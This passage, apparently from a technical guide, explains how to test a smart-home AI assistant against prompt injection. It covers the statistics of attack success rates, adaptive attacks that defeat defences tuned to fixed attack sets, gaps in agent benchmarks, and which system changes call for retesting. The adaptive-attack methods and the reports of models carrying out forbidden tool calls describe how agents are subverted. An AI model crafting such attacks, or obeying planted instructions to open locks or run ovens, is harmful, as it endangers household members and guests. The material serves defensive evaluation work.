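The second row applies to any system with no unsafe executions in Zhang and colleagues' 14 clips, if those clips are treated as a random sample. The last row matches the highest acceptable success rate for the front-door lock in the earlier example. Cartagena and Teixeira's 17,496 planned runs cost about $120, so 15,000 similar runs, enough for the last row, would cost about $100, though conversations with twenty earlier turns would cost more.

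Repeating the same attack doesn't make the trials independent. If a tester runs 30 wordings ten times each, and each wording either always works or never does, the 300 runs provide only 30 informative trials. If none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 9.5%. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each configuration three times and acknowledge that such runs are correlated. When they kept only one run per configuration, 13 of 16 statistically significant comparisons between instructions remained significant.

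A bound for all the trials combined also may not hold for every device. If the 300 trials are spread evenly over the six devices, only 50 target the front door, so the bound for the door is 5.8%.

Repeated trials are useful for parts that can vary, such as the model and the voice recognition. The policy check always returns the same result for a given call, so repeating the call 300 times adds nothing. The tester should try every rule once on each side of its limit, such as 21 and 22 °C for the teenager's thermostat. SEAgent's 0% attack success rate mostly confirms that its rules work as written.

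### When the attacker changes the wording

The 1% bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker who searches for the most effective wording may succeed more often, because a fixed set of attacks measures only how well the average wording works.

Developers can also tune a defence, deliberately or not, to the attacks in a public set. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that mark or repeat parts of the context to remind the model what the user wants, but adaptive search raised the rate above 95%.

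Those attackers had large computing resources, and some had detailed access to the model, so the results describe a worst case. Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less. Their program keeps a ranked list of attempts, and a language model uses it to guess why some worked and to write the next one. The attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, which a real attacker could also find out. PIGuard, a classifier, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.

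Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that agent, but only Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, also resisted the adaptive attacks. This is good evidence for checking calls outside the model, though the agent used GPT-4o-mini, which is an old model.

For the example house, a tester could let an attacking model rewrite the outside sender's message after each failure, and report the success rate along with the number of tries allowed. The tester should save any message that works and run it again after every change to the system. Blocking the saved attacks shows only that known weaknesses are fixed, so the tester has to keep searching for new ones.

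### What existing benchmarks cover

*InjecAgent* (2024), the first benchmark of indirect prompt injection for agents with tools, lists manipulating smart-home devices among the possible harms. But Ma and colleagues point out that it scores agents on prepared inputs, not on a full task. AgentDojo runs the full task and records the resulting changes. Its 97 ordinary tasks take place in four simulated settings, none of them a home. The newer DecodingTrust-Agent benchmark covers 14 domains and more than 50 environments, many of which imitate office and payment services.

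*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds a more general weakness in current benchmarks. The agent's next step usually depends only on the user's original request, so a prewritten attack can work without adapting to what the agent finds. But a home assistant often has to make decisions based on what it reads during a task, such as when it lets in a courier who has just arrived.

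The table compares some of the benchmarks nearest to the household's needs.

| Benchmark | Physical devices | Several users | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InjecAgent* | Among the attack targets | No | No |
| AgentDojo | No | No | No |
| SimuHome | 17 simulated types | No | No |
| PromptShield-Home | Filmed scenes in a home | In a few scenes | No |
| Cold-start study | One of 16 environments is a smart home | No | Up to 20 earlier tasks |
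| Yang and colleagues | No, only information | Yes | Ten rounds |

None of these combines all three. *NRT-Bench* (2026) comes close, but it simulates a plant control room, where an attacker has several turns to mislead a team of five operator agents. It measures harm by the state of the plant rather than by a model's rating of the text, an approach that would also suit tests in a home.

Robot benchmarks test for physical harm better than they test whether an agent stays within its permissions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that SafeAgentBench has 750 household tasks in ten hazard categories, including direct instructions such as putting bread on a stove and turning the stove on. Such instructions are dangerous whoever gives them, so they don't test whether the agent checks for permission. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) adds planted instructions, with 36 tasks on a real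 robot arm and a matching simulator.

Researchers have paid even less attention to people who never speak to the assistant. ToolEmu, an older benchmark, includes smart locks and home assistants among its 36 sets of tools. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) observes that ToolEmu and similar tests mainly measure harm to the person giving instructions. A household test should also count it as harm when the assistant sends a picture of a guest to a stranger, even if the owner loses nothing.

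The quickest way to fill these gaps may be to add attacks to a benchmark built to measure usefulness. Wang and colleagues' MetaPI software does this automatically by finding text that an outsider could have written and planting attacks there. They converted three benchmarks, covering personal apps, customer service and command-line work. No defence they tested was consistently both secure and useful. SimuHome, which has 600 test episodes, would be a suitable fourth benchmark. However, its agents mainly read device states and room conditions, so someone would first have to add messages, several users and the owner's rules.

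*SMH-Bench* (2026), another smart-home benchmark, covers multi-turn dialogue and personal memory. Those features would help a tester check whether an assistant remembers a household's preferences, but an escalation test also needs someone who tries to exploit the dialogue and memory.

### Which changes call for a retest

Test results apply only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that was tested. Changing any of these can make the results out of date, though not every change requires rerunning all 450 test combinations.

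| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything that depends on the model, with a new adaptive search |
| New wording in the assistant's instructions | The same, starting with the front door, oven and alarm |
| New tool or device | Every speaker and source against it, and sequences that combine it with existing tools |
| New standing permission | Every speaker and source that the permission could cover |
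| New memory or summary settings | Long conversations and delayed attacks |
| New rule in the policy check | The rule's limits and its interaction with older rules |

A deployment is worth retesting whenever its instructions change, even if the change looks minor. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when its instructions stressed safety and in 16% when they encouraged tool use. Changes to input settings are also worth testing. Zhang and colleagues' vision model correctly refused an action when given fewer than 64 video frames but began to execute it when given 64 or more.

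Adding a tool adds a row to the owner's table and also creates new pairs of calls to test. Six tools allow 36 ordered pairs, counting repeats of the same tool, and a seventh raises this to 49. Most of the 13 new pairs will be harmless, so the tester can begin with those in which the first call reads outside text and the second operates a lock, an oven or an alarm.

The tester should check whether a standing permission also works for people the owner didn't have in mind. If she created it to let her sister in, the tester should resend the sister's message from a stranger's number.

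The assistant can change without the owner doing anything, such as when a company updates the model behind it. The software should record the model version with each test and regularly run a short set of saved attacks and ordinary requests. If the results for either the attacks or the ordinary requests change noticeably, the owner can remove the assistant's access to the lock and the oven until someone has repeated the full test.
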